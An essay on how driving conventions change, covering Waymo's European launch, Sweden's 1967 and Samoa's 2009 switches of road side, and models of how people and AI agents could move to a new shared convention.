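Waymo plans to begin its European service in London, where traffic keeps left, and Munich, where it keeps right. Driving on the correct side is the easier part of adapting to each city, since law and custom agree on it and a map can record the direction of every lane. But software may still need further training on a local map, as a driving policy that Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained on Boston did when it was used in Singapore.

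An operator has to learn customs about merging or giving way by watching local traffic. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo was to start in Munich by mapping the streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. Such tests can show engineers where local drivers behave differently from what the software predicts, but not which of those differences the software should copy. A trained test driver may also drive more correctly than the locals, which would suit the British principle about data but reveal less about what other people expect.

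### The case for each

The law is easier to identify than custom. It is public and applies to everyone in the same place, and a regulator can check whether a vehicle obeyed it. Custom has to be inferred from behaviour that varies between drivers, streets and times of day. A company allowed to decide which laws people really follow could choose the customs that make its taxis faster.

Many common driving habits are dangerous. According to a figure cited by the Department for Transport, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. Some of that error is habitual, such as following too closely, and software trained on ordinary traffic could learn it.

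Those who favor custom reply that the law leaves too much open. It may require a driver to give way without defining how large a gap is enough, and sometimes, as with the truck, its rules conflict. A vehicle that waits whenever it is in doubt delays others, and in simulator studies people were more likely to take advantage of cautious vehicles. One respondent to an earlier British consultation warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious.

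Drivers also plan around what they expect others to do, so a lawful but unexpected stop can contribute to a crash even if the driver behind is legally at fault. But this argument supports only customs that other people rely on, so it does not justify a rolling stop at an empty intersection. It also does not settle what to do at a pedestrian crossing, where the driver behind may expect the vehicle to set off early and the pedestrian expects it to wait. The pedestrian has more to lose, which is a reason to follow the law there.

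When the law doesn't cover a situation or contradicts itself, a vehicle can follow custom without breaking a clear rule. When the law is clear but other drivers expect something else, a vehicle can often obey the law and still avoid surprising them. For example, it can start slowing earlier before a stop sign so that the driver behind can tell it is going to stop. Early warning helps less when a vehicle joins a fast road where everyone is speeding, because the difference in speed is itself a hazard.

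## Countries that changed the side of the road they drive on

Changing the side of the road a country drives on is hard, because anyone who switches earlier or later than the others will meet them head-on. Several countries have done it anyway. Sweden's change in 1967 is the best documented, partly because its planners ran experiments beforehand. Samoa's change in 2009 is a useful comparison because it left most cars with the steering wheel on the wrong side, whereas most Swedish cars already had the wheel on the correct side for the new rule.

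### Why Sweden changed

Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left, while people in Norway, Finland and Denmark drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament nevertheless voted in May 1963, by almost six to one, to switch to the right. Baldwin, who worked for the US Bureau of Public Roads and was in Stockholm for the change, explained the reasons in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* (1968).

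Traffic across Sweden's borders was growing, from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to an expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were both rising faster than the number of crossings. The authorities assumed that the difference in traffic rules was the cause. This is plausible but unproven. The rules had always differed, which would explain a high accident rate better than a rising one. The rate may have risen because newer travellers had less practice at changing sides.

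Waiting had also made the change more expensive. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million (about $120 million) by 1967. Some of the increase was due to inflation, but there were also many more vehicles and roads to convert. A little over half of the final sum went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles, about 40% on roads and traffic controls, and about 5% on information and training. A special tax on vehicles paid for nearly all of it.

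In a motion in the Riksdag (1967), the Swedish parliament, some politicians asked to delay the switch until September 1969. They argued that the roads needed improving first, and that researchers should establish whether right-hand traffic would be safer at all. They also objected to a date in September, because children would have too little time to prepare after the summer holiday. The planners, however, liked September because schools would just have reopened, so teachers could remind children of the new rule in the weeks when they most needed it.

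### Preparing the roads

In Sweden, much of the work had to be done while traffic still kept left, so new equipment had to be harmless until the day of the change. Workers put duplicates of many signs on the right-hand side well in advance, which also gave drivers time to get used to them. They installed signs that would have misled people, such as those with directional arrows, under covers. Swedish road markings had always been yellow, but the new ones were white, and the authorities told drivers to obey the yellow lines until the change and the white ones afterwards. Workers left the heads off some of the white arrows until the last day.

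Buses were a bigger problem because their doors were on the left. Operators rebuilt some and replaced others. By the day of the change, 1,650 of the country's 7,700 buses had doors on both sides and could run on either side of the road.

Some equipment could not serve both conventions. Many of Stockholm's traffic lights relied on sensors in the road, and engineers did not want to install sensors for right-hand traffic while cars still kept left. Most of the city's lights therefore ran on fixed timings at first. Tram platforms had to stay in place until the trams stopped running, a few hours before the change.

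The change also reversed the convention for yielding. Swedish drivers, who had yielded to vehicles coming from the left, now had to yield to those coming from the right.

### Why drivers did not practise

Swedes heard about the switch to driving on the right for years before it happened. According to Popular Science, every household received a 32-page pamphlet, available in nine languages, and a song telling people to keep right reached number five in the charts. But the planners decided against training people to drive on the right beforehand.

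They based this decision on experiments with simulated driving. Drivers who switched from left-hand to right-hand traffic and back made more mistakes than drivers who stayed on the left. A questionnaire among Swedes who had driven abroad and returned suggested the same. Practising the new convention early would therefore have made drivers more dangerous while the old one was still in force. Baldwin does not say how many people took part or how many more mistakes the drivers who switched made.

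Another experiment tested whether habits depend on familiar surroundings. Drivers who moved to a new environment when the change took effect made fewer errors than those who stayed. But when they returned to their usual environment, they made more errors than those who had never left. The new environment apparently only postponed the relearning, and the planners did not recommend using one.

Pedestrians were also used to left-hand traffic. Photographs of people crossing the road showed that 70% looked to the right before stepping off the kerb and only 15% looked to the left, where the nearest cars would soon be coming from. To help them, nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings in the first days of right-hand traffic. The volunteers wore white cuffs and reminded people of the change, but had no police powers.

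### The morning of 3 September 1967

In most of the country, the authorities banned ordinary traffic for five hours early on a Sunday. In Stockholm, where workers had many junctions to rebuild, the ban lasted 28 hours. Any vehicles still on the road had to stop at 4:50 a.m., cross carefully to the right and wait until 5:00 before driving on.

The share of drivers keeping right thus went from zero to nearly one while hardly anyone was driving. If people had chosen their own dates to switch, the share would have passed through one half, when half of all meetings would be between drivers keeping to different sides. No Swede had to switch before the others, so the change didn't need a committed minority or the build-up of chance errors that moves populations between conventions in models of stochastic stability.

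Drivers still lapsed after the ban. In a survey for the official commission, the average driver admitted to having slipped back to the left at least once, but a lapse is brief. If one driver in 500 was on the wrong side at any moment (q = 0.002), only 2q(1−q), or 0.4%, of meetings would have been mismatches. Most drivers were also ready for lapses. The transport-safety researcher Missy Rudin-Brown told Popular Science that someone who turned the wrong way would at least be facing people who half expected it.

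Lower speed limits made the remaining mismatches less dangerous. The limit in towns fell from 50 to 40 km/h. On ordinary roads outside towns, it was 60 km/h for two days and then 70, and the authorities had raised it to 80 by the end of October.

Pedestrians adapted less well. A report from late October found that about twice as many looked the wrong way first as had done so before the change. One Swedish psychologist expected some people to remain prone to reacting incorrectly until 2020.

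Public opinion moved quickly, and nearly two months after the change, 57% of Swedes approved of it and 20% were opposed. The arguments had not necessarily persuaded them, since few people would want to go through the upheaval again to restore the old convention once everyone else keeps right. Baldwin wondered whether the poll showed anything more than "acceptance of the inevitable".

### How long the fall in accidents lasted

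Sweden had 157 accidents on the day of the change, far fewer than on a typical day, and only a few were serious. Over the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season, while the total number of accidents was about average. More cyclists and moped riders than usual were injured in the first few weeks. Traffic was only very slightly lighter than normal, too little to explain the drop in fatal accidents.

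Accounts of what happened next conflict. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* reports that insurance claims fell by 40% and took two years to return to their earlier level. In another common version, claims returned to normal within six weeks, while the accident rate took until 1969. The second version fits Baldwin's figures better, because an average number of accidents in September and October is hard to reconcile with claims staying 40% lower for two years. MoneyWeek probably combined two separate figures.

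Deaths are easier to check. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), a volume of official Swedish statistics, lists them for every year since 1960.

| Year | Road deaths in Sweden | Compared with 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1,308 | −0.4% |
| 1965 | 1,313 | 0% |
| 1966 | 1,313 | – |
| 1967 | 1,077 | −18% |
| 1968 | 1,262 | −4% |
| 1969 | 1,275 | −3% |
| 1970 | 1,307 | −0.5% |
| 1971 | 1,213 | −8% |

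Most of the fall had reversed by 1968, and all but a trace of it by 1970. Most of it therefore lasted only months, and "two years" fairly describes only the small remainder.

Even the 1967 figure is hard to interpret, because only a third of that year came after the change. If people had died at the 1966 rate until September, the rate would have had to fall by more than half for the rest of the year to bring the total down to 1,077. Either the autumn was extraordinarily safe or part of the fall came before the change. The safety campaign could have caused an earlier fall, but driving on the right could not.

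Caution is the obvious explanation for the rest. Drivers who expect others to make mistakes slow down and leave more room, then relax when the mistakes don't happen. The lower speed limits also helped. On this evidence alone, Sweden's experience would show that a country can change its convention without a rise in deaths, but not whether the new convention was safer than the old one.

### Which side the steering wheel was on

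Sweden had an unusual reason to expect a lasting benefit from switching to the right. Almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, because of international trade and buyers' preferences. In left-hand traffic, this put the driver next to the kerb, an arrangement the economist Felix Roesel calls "wrong-hand drive". A driver sitting there could not see past the vehicle in front to overtake without moving partly into the path of oncoming traffic. Changing sides solved this problem overnight without anyone replacing a car, although owners had to pay for new headlamps.

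Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimated this effect using Sweden's 1967 switch of driving side. Simply comparing Sweden before and after the switch would mix its effect with those of traffic growth, better cars and everything else that changed over those years. Roesel therefore used a version of the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison country from several real ones.

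With this method, researchers normally choose a weighted average of other countries that matches the country of interest before an event, and treat any gap that opens afterwards as the event's effect. Roesel did the reverse, matching Sweden to other European countries after 1967, when they all drove on the right in cars with the wheel on the left and so should be alike.

1. Choose weights wⱼ for the other countries, none of them negative and adding up to 1, so that Σ wⱼYⱼₜ is as close as possible to Sweden's accident rate Yₜ in the years t after 1967.
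2. Keep those weights and calculate the gap Yₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ for the years before 1967. A positive gap is the extra risk that Sweden ran while it drove on the left in the wrong cars.

Roesel concluded that right-hand traffic reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. The estimate doesn't rely on comparing the autumn of 1967, when drivers were careful, with the months before it. Right-hand traffic should have the opposite effect in a country where most cars have the steering wheel on the right, so the estimate doesn't mean that the right is a safer side than the left.

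A 30% reduction could have lasted even though deaths returned to their old number, if deaths would otherwise have kept rising. Sweden had more cars every year, and Popular Science notes that deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling even as total deaths gradually rose again. Drivers may also have offset some of the benefit of a better view by going faster. Before the change, the Swedish authorities found that overtaking took a shorter distance in countries with right-hand traffic, and guessed that drivers there overtook at higher speeds because they could see more.

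The size of the estimate is harder to accept. If the change cut deaths in 1970 by 30%, to 1,307, Sweden would have had about 1,870 without it, or 42% more than in 1966. Deaths were still rising in much of western Europe in the late 1960s, which is presumably why Sweden compares well, but Swedish deaths had been flat from 1964 to 1966, and a 42% rise in four years would have been steep.

Part of the gap may have other causes. At about the same time, Sweden introduced new rules for pedestrians, a ban on crossing certain solid lines and new speed limits, and a synthetic control cannot separate their effects from that of the change of side. Roesel told Popular Science that the change of side was the more likely cause. The mechanism is credible and the direction of the effect is probably right, but the 30% attributed to the position of the steering wheel may include some of the effect of the other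 measures.

### Samoa in 2009

Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left on 7 September 2009. About 170,000 Samoans lived in Australia and New Zealand, where traffic keeps left, and the government wanted them to be able to send home cheap used right-hand-drive cars. The switch had nothing to do with encounters between drivers, since cars from Samoa and New Zealand never meet on the road.

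Of the 18,789 vehicles already in Samoa, 14,541 (77%) had the steering wheel on the left and became wrong-hand drive on the day of the change. Samoa's *Road Transport Reform Act 2008* let their owners keep using them. The change might have made drivers more cautious, as it did in Sweden, but it would have worsened visibility for drivers of these vehicles, whereas Sweden's change improved it.

Opponents formed a group called People Against Switching Sides and asked the Supreme Court of Samoa (2009) to strike down the parts of the Act that ordered the change. They argued that the change threatened the constitutional right to life and discriminated against owners of cars with the steering wheel on the left, which were not designed for the new side of the road.

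All three road-safety experts who testified agreed that the change carried risks. Thomas Triggs, an Australian professor appearing for the opponents, admired Sweden's four years of preparation and called Samoa's measures "marginal". He expected more deaths, especially at night, partly because many cars would keep headlamps made for right-hand traffic, whereas Sweden had replaced its headlamps. Paul Hillier, the government's expert, accepted that crashes would increase but thought lower speeds would make them less severe.

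The court rejected the challenge on 28 August, ten days before the change. It read the right to life as protecting only against intentional killing. It found no unlawful discrimination, because every driver would be subject to the same rules even if some faced a greater risk. It accepted that accidents would probably increase, but not that deaths would.

That last finding rested on weak statistics. The court noted that accidents and deaths in Samoa had moved in the same direction by similar amounts in only one recent year. But there were only 97 deaths in five years, or about 19 a year, and a number that small varies by four or five from year to year by chance alone. The court could not have detected even a strong connection between accidents and deaths from these figures.

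The court also misapplied the example of Sweden. It suggested that head-on collisions increased after Sweden's change probably because drivers with the wheel on the left had a poor view when overtaking. But Sweden's change had improved the view for those drivers. If head-on collisions did increase there, a likelier cause is that some drivers lapsed into driving on the left.

Though the government won, the judge criticised it for releasing so little information about its plans and for not first consulting the people it was putting at risk.

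### Samoa's precautions and what followed

Samoa's preparations were shorter and cheaper than Sweden's. The Land Transport Authority began a 248-day plan in November 2008. Its staff visited more than 150 primary schools, and workers painted arrows on all the main roads and installed many speed humps. The government announced that it would cut all speed limits, which had been as high as 35 mph, by 10 mph. About 380 of Samoa's 440 police officers were to take part in the operation.

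The authority also opened a practice area for driving on the left, although the results of Sweden's experiments were a reason not to. The judge described it as "probably the loneliest piece of road in this country", so it may have done little good or harm because apparently few people used it.

The Independent reported no crashes and a mood of national celebration on the first day. Buses were the main problem because their doors now opened into the middle of the road. RNZ (2009) reported that the two main bus owners' associations had withdrawn their services until the government helped pay to move the doors. Only 18 buses had been converted by the end of the first week, and the authorities banned the rest, which left hundreds of people stranded on their way to work or school.

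The NZ Herald's *Samoa's switch to left claims first victim* reported the first serious accident, five days after the change. A bus on the wrong side of the road hit a 12-year-old boy, leaving him in critical condition. The driver failed to follow the new convention, and the position of the steering wheel may have had nothing to do with it.

A year later, RNZ's correspondent in Apia, the capital, reported more accidents and deaths but said careless driving had caused most of them. This is difficult to judge from outside, because a driver who forgets which side to use is also careless, and the court had heard that most accidents have several causes. Transport Business' *Samoa switches sides*, which describes the review Hillier and a colleague did for the government, had warned that it would be hard to tell which crashes the change had caused. The reviewers recommended at least six months of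 monitoring. *10 years since the Samoan road switch* (2019), a retrospective by their employer, ARRB, calls the change a success but contains no accident figures.

A rough calculation shows that a real increase in deaths could easily have gone unnoticed. If having the steering wheel on the correct side cuts risk by 30%, having it on the wrong side raises risk by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If that applied to 77% of Samoa's vehicles, deaths would rise by about a third, from 19 a year to about 26. In a single year, that rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. The true effect may have been smaller, because speeds were low and drivers most need to see ahead when overtaking at speed. Lower speed limits would also have hidden some of any increase.

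The absence of a reported disaster is good evidence that Samoans learned the new convention quickly, but cars with the steering wheel on the wrong side may still have caused harm.

### Iceland and Okinawa

Iceland had planned to switch to driving on the right decades before it did, but the plan lapsed when British forces occupied the island in the Second World War and military vehicles outnumbered civilian ones. Parliament revived the plan in 1964, and the country switched at 6 a.m. on 26 May 1968, less than nine months after Sweden.

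The Japanese prefecture of Okinawa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left on 30 July 1978. It had driven on the right under American administration after the Second World War, and continued to do so for six years after its return in 1972 to Japan, where traffic keeps left. Japan could tolerate two conventions for that long because open sea separated Okinawa from the rest of the country.

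### How Europe came to drive on the right

Sweden was the last country on the European mainland to change sides. According to Young's *The Economics of Convention*, each town or province had its own rule when few people travelled far. As traffic grew, local rules merged into regional and then national ones. This took longest where political authority was most divided, as in Italy.

Without the French Revolution, the process might have led the whole continent to keep left. In Young's account, carriages in France and many other parts of Europe kept left before the Revolution, and people on foot often kept right to face them. People therefore came to associate the left with the privileged and the right with everyone else. The revolutionaries switched carriages to the right for symbolic reasons, and Napoleon's armies took the new rule to some of the countries they occupied.

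From there the right-hand rule spread slowly east. A country whose neighbours all kept right had a reason to switch, especially if it was small, because a larger share of its traffic crossed the border. Portugal, whose only land neighbour is Spain, changed in the late 1920s. Hungary and Czechoslovakia changed under German pressure around the time of the Second World War. The spread took almost two centuries, from the revolution to Sweden's change.

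Explanations of how the sides originally differed are much less certain. Baldwin, for example, gave a different explanation, in which drivers who sat on the coach kept left and those who rode one of the horses kept right.

### Changes made region by region

Austria changed one region at a time. Vorarlberg and Tyrol, the provinces nearest to right-driving Switzerland, changed first, and Vienna, in the east, did not change until Germany annexed the country in 1938. According to the car insurer Hagerty, Canadian drivers in 1919 kept left in British Columbia and in the Maritime provinces on the Atlantic coast, but right in Ontario. In Italy, drivers in several large cities still kept left in the 1920s, while those in the surrounding countryside kept right.

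In each of these changes, everyone within a region had to switch at the same time, as everyone in Sweden did. Drivers therefore nearly always met others following the same convention, even when the country as a whole was evenly split. A region could also convert its signs and trams without waiting for the rest of the country.

When regions of a country drove on different sides, drivers had to switch sides at the border between them. A motorist going from Innsbruck to Vienna in the mid-1930s had to do this, and in Italy the border could be the edge of a city. Such a border does little harm while few people cross it, which helps explain why these arrangements lasted for years. It does more harm as traffic grows, and it is most dangerous for visitors, who are used to driving on the other side.

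Young gives no accident figures for these borders. The closest substitute is an account of Sweden before it changed sides in 1967. Anders Englund, a psychologist who worked on the change, told 99% Invisible that accidents among Swedes abroad and foreigners in Sweden had been the biggest problem and had "increased continuously".

The Swedish experiments suggest that the trip home across such a border was dangerous too. People in the experiments who switched sides and then switched back made more mistakes on the side they had always used, and a driver who crosses the border and returns makes the same two switches. When a country changes region by region, people who live near a border may have to switch back and forth every day for years, whereas a nationwide change requires each driver to relearn the rule only once.

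## Ways to change a convention shared by people and AI agents

A population of people and AI agents can move to a new convention gradually, with each person or developer switching at a different time, or all at once on an announced day. It can also give each convention its own zone, or let AI agents learn both and use one with people and the other among themselves. The choice depends mainly on how many mismatches each method causes and how serious they are.

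### A gradual change compared with a one-day switch

Suppose that the share q of drivers following the new convention rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, and that drivers meet at random. The mismatch rate at any moment is 2q(1−q), so the average over the year is

∫₀¹ 2q(1−q) dq = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

A third of all meetings during the change are therefore mismatches. In another third, both drivers follow the old convention, and in the rest both follow the new one. These proportions are the same however long the change takes, but a longer change includes more meetings and so causes more mismatches. A one-year change causes as many mismatches as there are meetings in 122 days, and a ten-year change causes as many as there are meetings in more than three years.

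Suppose that everyone switches on the same day, and that each driver at first lapses into the old convention 2% of the time. On the first day, 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of meetings are mismatches. If the lapses decline steadily to zero over six weeks, about 2% of meetings in that period are mismatches, which is as many as all the meetings in 0.8 days. The one-year change causes almost 150 times as many mismatches. A gradual change would have to finish in two and a half days to cause as few as the one-day switch.

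Under assumptions less favourable to the one-day switch, it still causes fewer mismatches than gradual change, but by a smaller margin. If drivers lapsed 20% of the time at first, the switch would cause about seven days' worth of mismatches. If the new convention instead spread along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which passes quickly through the middle, 21% of meetings would be mismatches while its share rose from 1% to 99%.

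Gradual change can still be the better choice when mismatches do little harm, because a public switch is expensive to organise; Sweden's cost about $120 million. With a million meetings a day, the one-year change would cause about 121 million more mismatches than the one-day switch. Assuming the gradual change cost nothing to organise, it would be cheaper overall if each mismatch cost less than about a dollar. An awkward greeting meets that condition, but a head-on collision costs vastly more.

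Gradual change also has an advantage when nobody is sure that the new convention is better. Easley and Kleinberg (2010) note in *Cascading Behavior in Networks* that an innovation spreads more easily if people can limit their risk by adopting it bit by bit. If 1% of drivers try a new convention, only about 2% of meetings are mismatches, and the trial can end at any time, whereas reversing a public switch takes a second one. But such a trial reveals little about how the new convention would work, because 99% of the drivers its participants meet follow the old one. A trial in a separate zone would be more informative.

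### Gradual replacement

A convention can be replaced gradually without an organiser, as people copy one another and new vehicles and software replace old ones. But the first to switch must be able to tolerate the mismatches. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, points out that anyone who drove on the right in a left-driving country to demonstrate its advantages "would end up dead". Mackie reports that a religious party in Pakistan, where traffic keeps left, once decreed that the pious must drive on the right. It withdrew the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

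A new convention can stop spreading even if it is better and less risky than the old one. Easley and Kleinberg describe a network of 17 people in which a match on the new convention is worth 3, a match on the old one 2 and a mismatch 0. A person switches once at least two fifths of their contacts have switched. Two people start and five more follow, but then the change stops because the other ten belong to groups whose members deal mostly with each other. With this threshold, a group can hold out if each member has more than three fifths of their contacts inside it.

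A small improvement to the new convention can restart its spread. If a match on it is worth 4 instead of 3, the threshold for switching falls to one third and everyone eventually switches. Persuading one well-placed person can also lead a group of seven to switch, while persuading one of that person's neighbours may lead no one else to switch. For AI agents, where a developer introduces a new convention can therefore matter as much as how many agents follow it.

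An intermediate convention may ease the transition, but people may also stay with it. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021) models both possibilities and applies the model to female genital cutting in Somalia, where families have moved from an invasive form to a milder one. Automated vehicles could similarly lead people towards a more efficient convention by merging with slightly smaller gaps each year. There is no usable intermediate step between driving on the left and driving on the right.

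### Separate zones

If each convention has its own zone, nearly everyone within a zone follows the same convention. Austria used zones when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, province by province, and clusters of automated vehicles survived in simulations for a similar reason. A city could reserve certain lanes or streets for automated vehicles that coordinate in their own way.

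The arrangement works only if few people cross the border. Suppose 10% of the drivers in each zone are visitors from the other, and they lapse into their home convention 2% of the time. Then 0.2% of drivers are following the wrong convention at any moment, and 0.4% of meetings are mismatches. That rate is low, but new visitors keep arriving, and after about seven months the zones have caused as many mismatches as the one-day switch.

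Software can reliably switch conventions at a zone border that appears on its map, so people would make most of the mistakes. Pedestrians and ambulances would also have to move through both zones. A zone may become permanent, because people who rarely leave it have no reason to give up its convention. Zones are therefore more useful for testing a new convention than for getting everyone to adopt it.

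### AI agents with two conventions

People who live near a language border often speak both languages. *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2007) added this "bilingual" option to a model of how technology spreads. Users can keep the old technology B, adopt the new technology A, or use both at an extra cost. In the model, B sometimes survives only if this cost is neither too low nor too high.

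Easley and Kleinberg explain why with people standing in a line, each of whom deals with two neighbours. Let a match on B be worth 1 and a match on A 1.5, and let c be the cost of using both. Everyone starts on B except a small group committed to A. The person next to this group has one neighbour on A and one on B, and gets

- 1.5 from using A;
- 1 from using B;
- 2.5 − c from using both.

If c is above 1, this person chooses A. The next person then faces the same choice, so A spreads down the line. If c is below 1, the first person uses both technologies. The next person can then get 2 by using B with both neighbours, or 2.5 − c by using both technologies, so they will use both only if c is below 0.5.

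| Cost of using both (c) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Use of both spreads, and people then drop B |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | One person on each side of the group uses both, and everyone beyond keeps B |
| Above 1 | A spreads directly |

In the middle case, the bilingual people keep users of B from running into mismatches, so those users have no reason to switch. According to *On a Coupled Adoption-Opinion Framework for Competing Innovations* (2026), a 2018 study by Min and San Miguel also found that two technologies can coexist under a wider range of conditions when some people use both.

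The model gives everyone the same cost c, but a second convention is easy for software to add and hard for people to learn. In a mixed population, the AI agents may therefore learn both conventions while people keep to one. With the payoffs above and random meetings, a person gains by switching to A once more than 40% of the others use only A. If those others are AI agents that can use both, the person can still use B with everyone, so switching helps only when AI agents make up more than two thirds of the population. If the agents always use B with people, even with a person who has switched to A, switching never helps. So agents that can use both conventions protect people from mismatches but make the human convention harder to change.

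They also have to recognise whom they have met. Suppose that AI agents make up a share s of the population, and that each misjudges the other party with probability e. A mismatch occurs when exactly one party picks the wrong convention for the meeting, which happens at a rate of

2se(1−se).

If half the population are AI agents and they misjudge 1% of the parties they meet, about 1% of all meetings are mismatches. Two AI agents that mistake each other for people don't mismatch, because both use the human convention.

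AI agents benefit from their own convention only when they meet each other, which happens in a share s² of meetings. If g is the extra value of a match on that convention and m is the loss from a mismatch, a second convention is worthwhile only if g/m is above roughly 2e/s. In the example, g must be at least 4% of m. If AI agents make up only 5% of the population, g must be at least 40% of m, so a second convention is hardest to justify when AI agents are rare. A second convention could easily be worthwhile for a data format that two agents use to negotiate a purchase, but it is never worthwhile for the side of the road, because g is zero there.

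Marking AI agents would make them easier to recognise, but people can then take advantage of them, as some drivers did with marked automated vehicles. Alternatively, an agent could use the human convention unless the other party confirms electronically that it is an AI agent. But if the last confirmation gets lost, one agent switches to the new convention while the other keeps using the human one.

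Another option is a converter, which translates between two incompatible systems so that neither has to learn the other's convention. *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* points out that converters cost money and can make a system work less well. If translation adds a delay, it could be fatal on a road, even if the same delay would be harmless in a negotiation.

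### A simultaneous public switch

A public switch works because a driver who expects everyone else to change sides at five o'clock has good reason to do the same. The driver must also believe that the others expect it, so the switch has to be common knowledge, as in Lewis's definition of a convention.

Easley and Kleinberg illustrate this with an example by the political scientist Michael Chwe. Four people would each join a protest if they were sure that at least three people, including themselves, would take part. They form a square, and each knows whether the two neighbours are willing to protest but doesn't know about the person opposite. Everyone therefore knows of three willing people, including themselves, but nobody protests, because each person realises that the two neighbours don't know about each other and might stay at home if the fourth person turned out to be unwilling. If three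 of the four all knew about one another, those three would protest.

Sending every driver a private letter would not be enough to change a driving convention if nobody knew that the others had received one. Viewers of a widely watched broadcast know that many others have heard the same message. Chwe argues that Apple advertised the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl partly for this reason, since the computer was more useful if others bought it too. Before a switch involving AI agents, their developers would have to commit publicly to the date, so that people know what the agents will do.

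A public switch can be very dangerous if some people doubt that others will switch. If 10% of drivers stay on the old side for this reason, 18% of the first day's meetings will be between a driver following the old convention and one following the new.

The campaign against footbinding in China used public pledges to change what people expected of one another. Families bound their daughters' feet, which was painful and crippling, because they feared the girls would not find good husbands otherwise. According to Mackie, imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first safer because it gave the daughters possible husbands. A later society gained 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share of women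 with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919.

Mackie explains this change with two numbers. The first is the size of the smallest group whose members would be better off abandoning footbinding together, even if everyone else continued. The second, which is larger at first, is the tipping point beyond which all other families want to follow. Once the smaller group exists, its members have a reason to recruit others and publicise the harm footbinding does. As more people come to prefer natural feet, the tipping point falls until the group is large enough to pass it. Young agrees that the pledges worked because they changed many families' expectations at once.

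Families in a pledge association could arrange marriages with each other, but drivers can't choose to meet only those who have made the same pledge. A pledge to switch sides of the road therefore has to include nearly everyone on the same roads. Companies whose AI agents negotiate with one another can choose their partners, so a small association might be enough for them.

It is also uncertain how much the pledges helped end footbinding. *Economic correlates of footbinding*, a 2018 study, drew on interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women, mostly from rural inland China. Girls who did handicraft work, especially for sale, were more likely to have had their feet bound, whereas knowing about a ban made no clear difference. Mackie acknowledges an earlier finding by Hill Gates that rural women rarely remembered any campaign against footbinding. Factory goods may have ended the practice in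 many villages by making girls' handiwork less valuable. The rural evidence is less of a problem for Mackie's account of the cities, where footbinding ended earlier and the societies were more active.

Mackie proposed similar pledges to end female genital cutting in Africa, and later reported that villages in Senegal had invented them independently. But Efferson, Vogt and colleagues found in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* that the practice did not behave like a convention in 45 communities in Sudan. If families had mainly been trying to match one another, the cutting rate in each community should have been close to zero or 100%. Instead, the rates varied smoothly between these extremes, and families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that did not. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich statement that a public declaration in such places may simply gather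 the families who were already willing to stop.

Public pledges are most useful when people are waiting for each other to change. That is clearly true of which side of the road to drive on, but less clear for habits such as speeding, which many drivers have their own reasons to continue.

The table compares the four ways using the examples above.

| Way of changing | Mismatches in the first year | Mismatches in each later year | Main way of failing |
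|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement over one year | 122 days' worth | none | Close-knit groups keep the old convention |
| Separate zones | 1.5 days' worth | 1.5 days' worth | Traffic across the border grows |
| AI agents with two conventions | 3.6 days' worth | 3.6 days' worth | Agents misjudge whom they have met |
| One-day public switch | 0.8 days' worth | none | People doubt that others will switch |

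Zones and two-convention agents cause few mismatches partly because most people never have to change. If the aim is for everyone to follow the new convention, these methods can only be temporary steps.

### The argument for conforming first

These results support the rule that AI agents should follow the human convention until people and agents switch together.

1. Mismatches harm people who had no say in which convention the AI agents follow.
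2. Developers can teach AI agents the human convention more easily than people can unlearn it.
3. If AI agents follow another convention with people, mismatches will continue for as long as both conventions are in use.
4. If another convention is better, a public switch can establish it with far fewer mismatches than gradual change.
5. AI agents should therefore keep the human convention until there is a public switch.

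The first premise holds for the side of the road but not for every convention. In the merging game described earlier, a cautious driver does better against someone who merges at speed than against another cautious driver, while the faster driver gets nothing. AI agents that adopted the better convention early would take the whole loss themselves, and people would gain. The argument is no reason to stop them, provided that the real payoffs resemble those in the game and cautious drivers don't face a greater risk of a crash.

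The second premise is also weaker for conventions that people can't easily describe. Mixed pairs in the tangram experiments still did poorly when GPT-5 was told to describe figures as people do, so an AI agent may be unable to conform to such a convention even if its developers want it to.

A more general objection is that the human convention may be the worse one, so waiting to change it also does harm. Suppose the harm from a mismatch is ten times the benefit of using the better convention in one meeting. During a one-year gradual change, a third of meetings bring the benefit and another third are mismatches. The population ends the year with a net loss equal to three years of full benefits, so it breaks even four years after the change began. Waiting for a public switch is better if it comes within about four years. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, it is worth waiting more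 than three centuries for the switch. The objection is therefore strong when mismatches do little harm and very weak when they are head-on collisions.

But people may never agree to switch. They often differ in how many others must change before they will, as a researcher explains in Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point*. One household might give up a practice once half of the community has done so, while another waits for 70%. A public switch can satisfy both, because each sees almost everyone else change, but someone has to call for it. Young observes that prominent people are often the least willing to lead such a change, since they have the most to lose if it fails. French politicians, for example, were among those who fought duels in the nineteenth century, when nine attempts to ban duelling failed.

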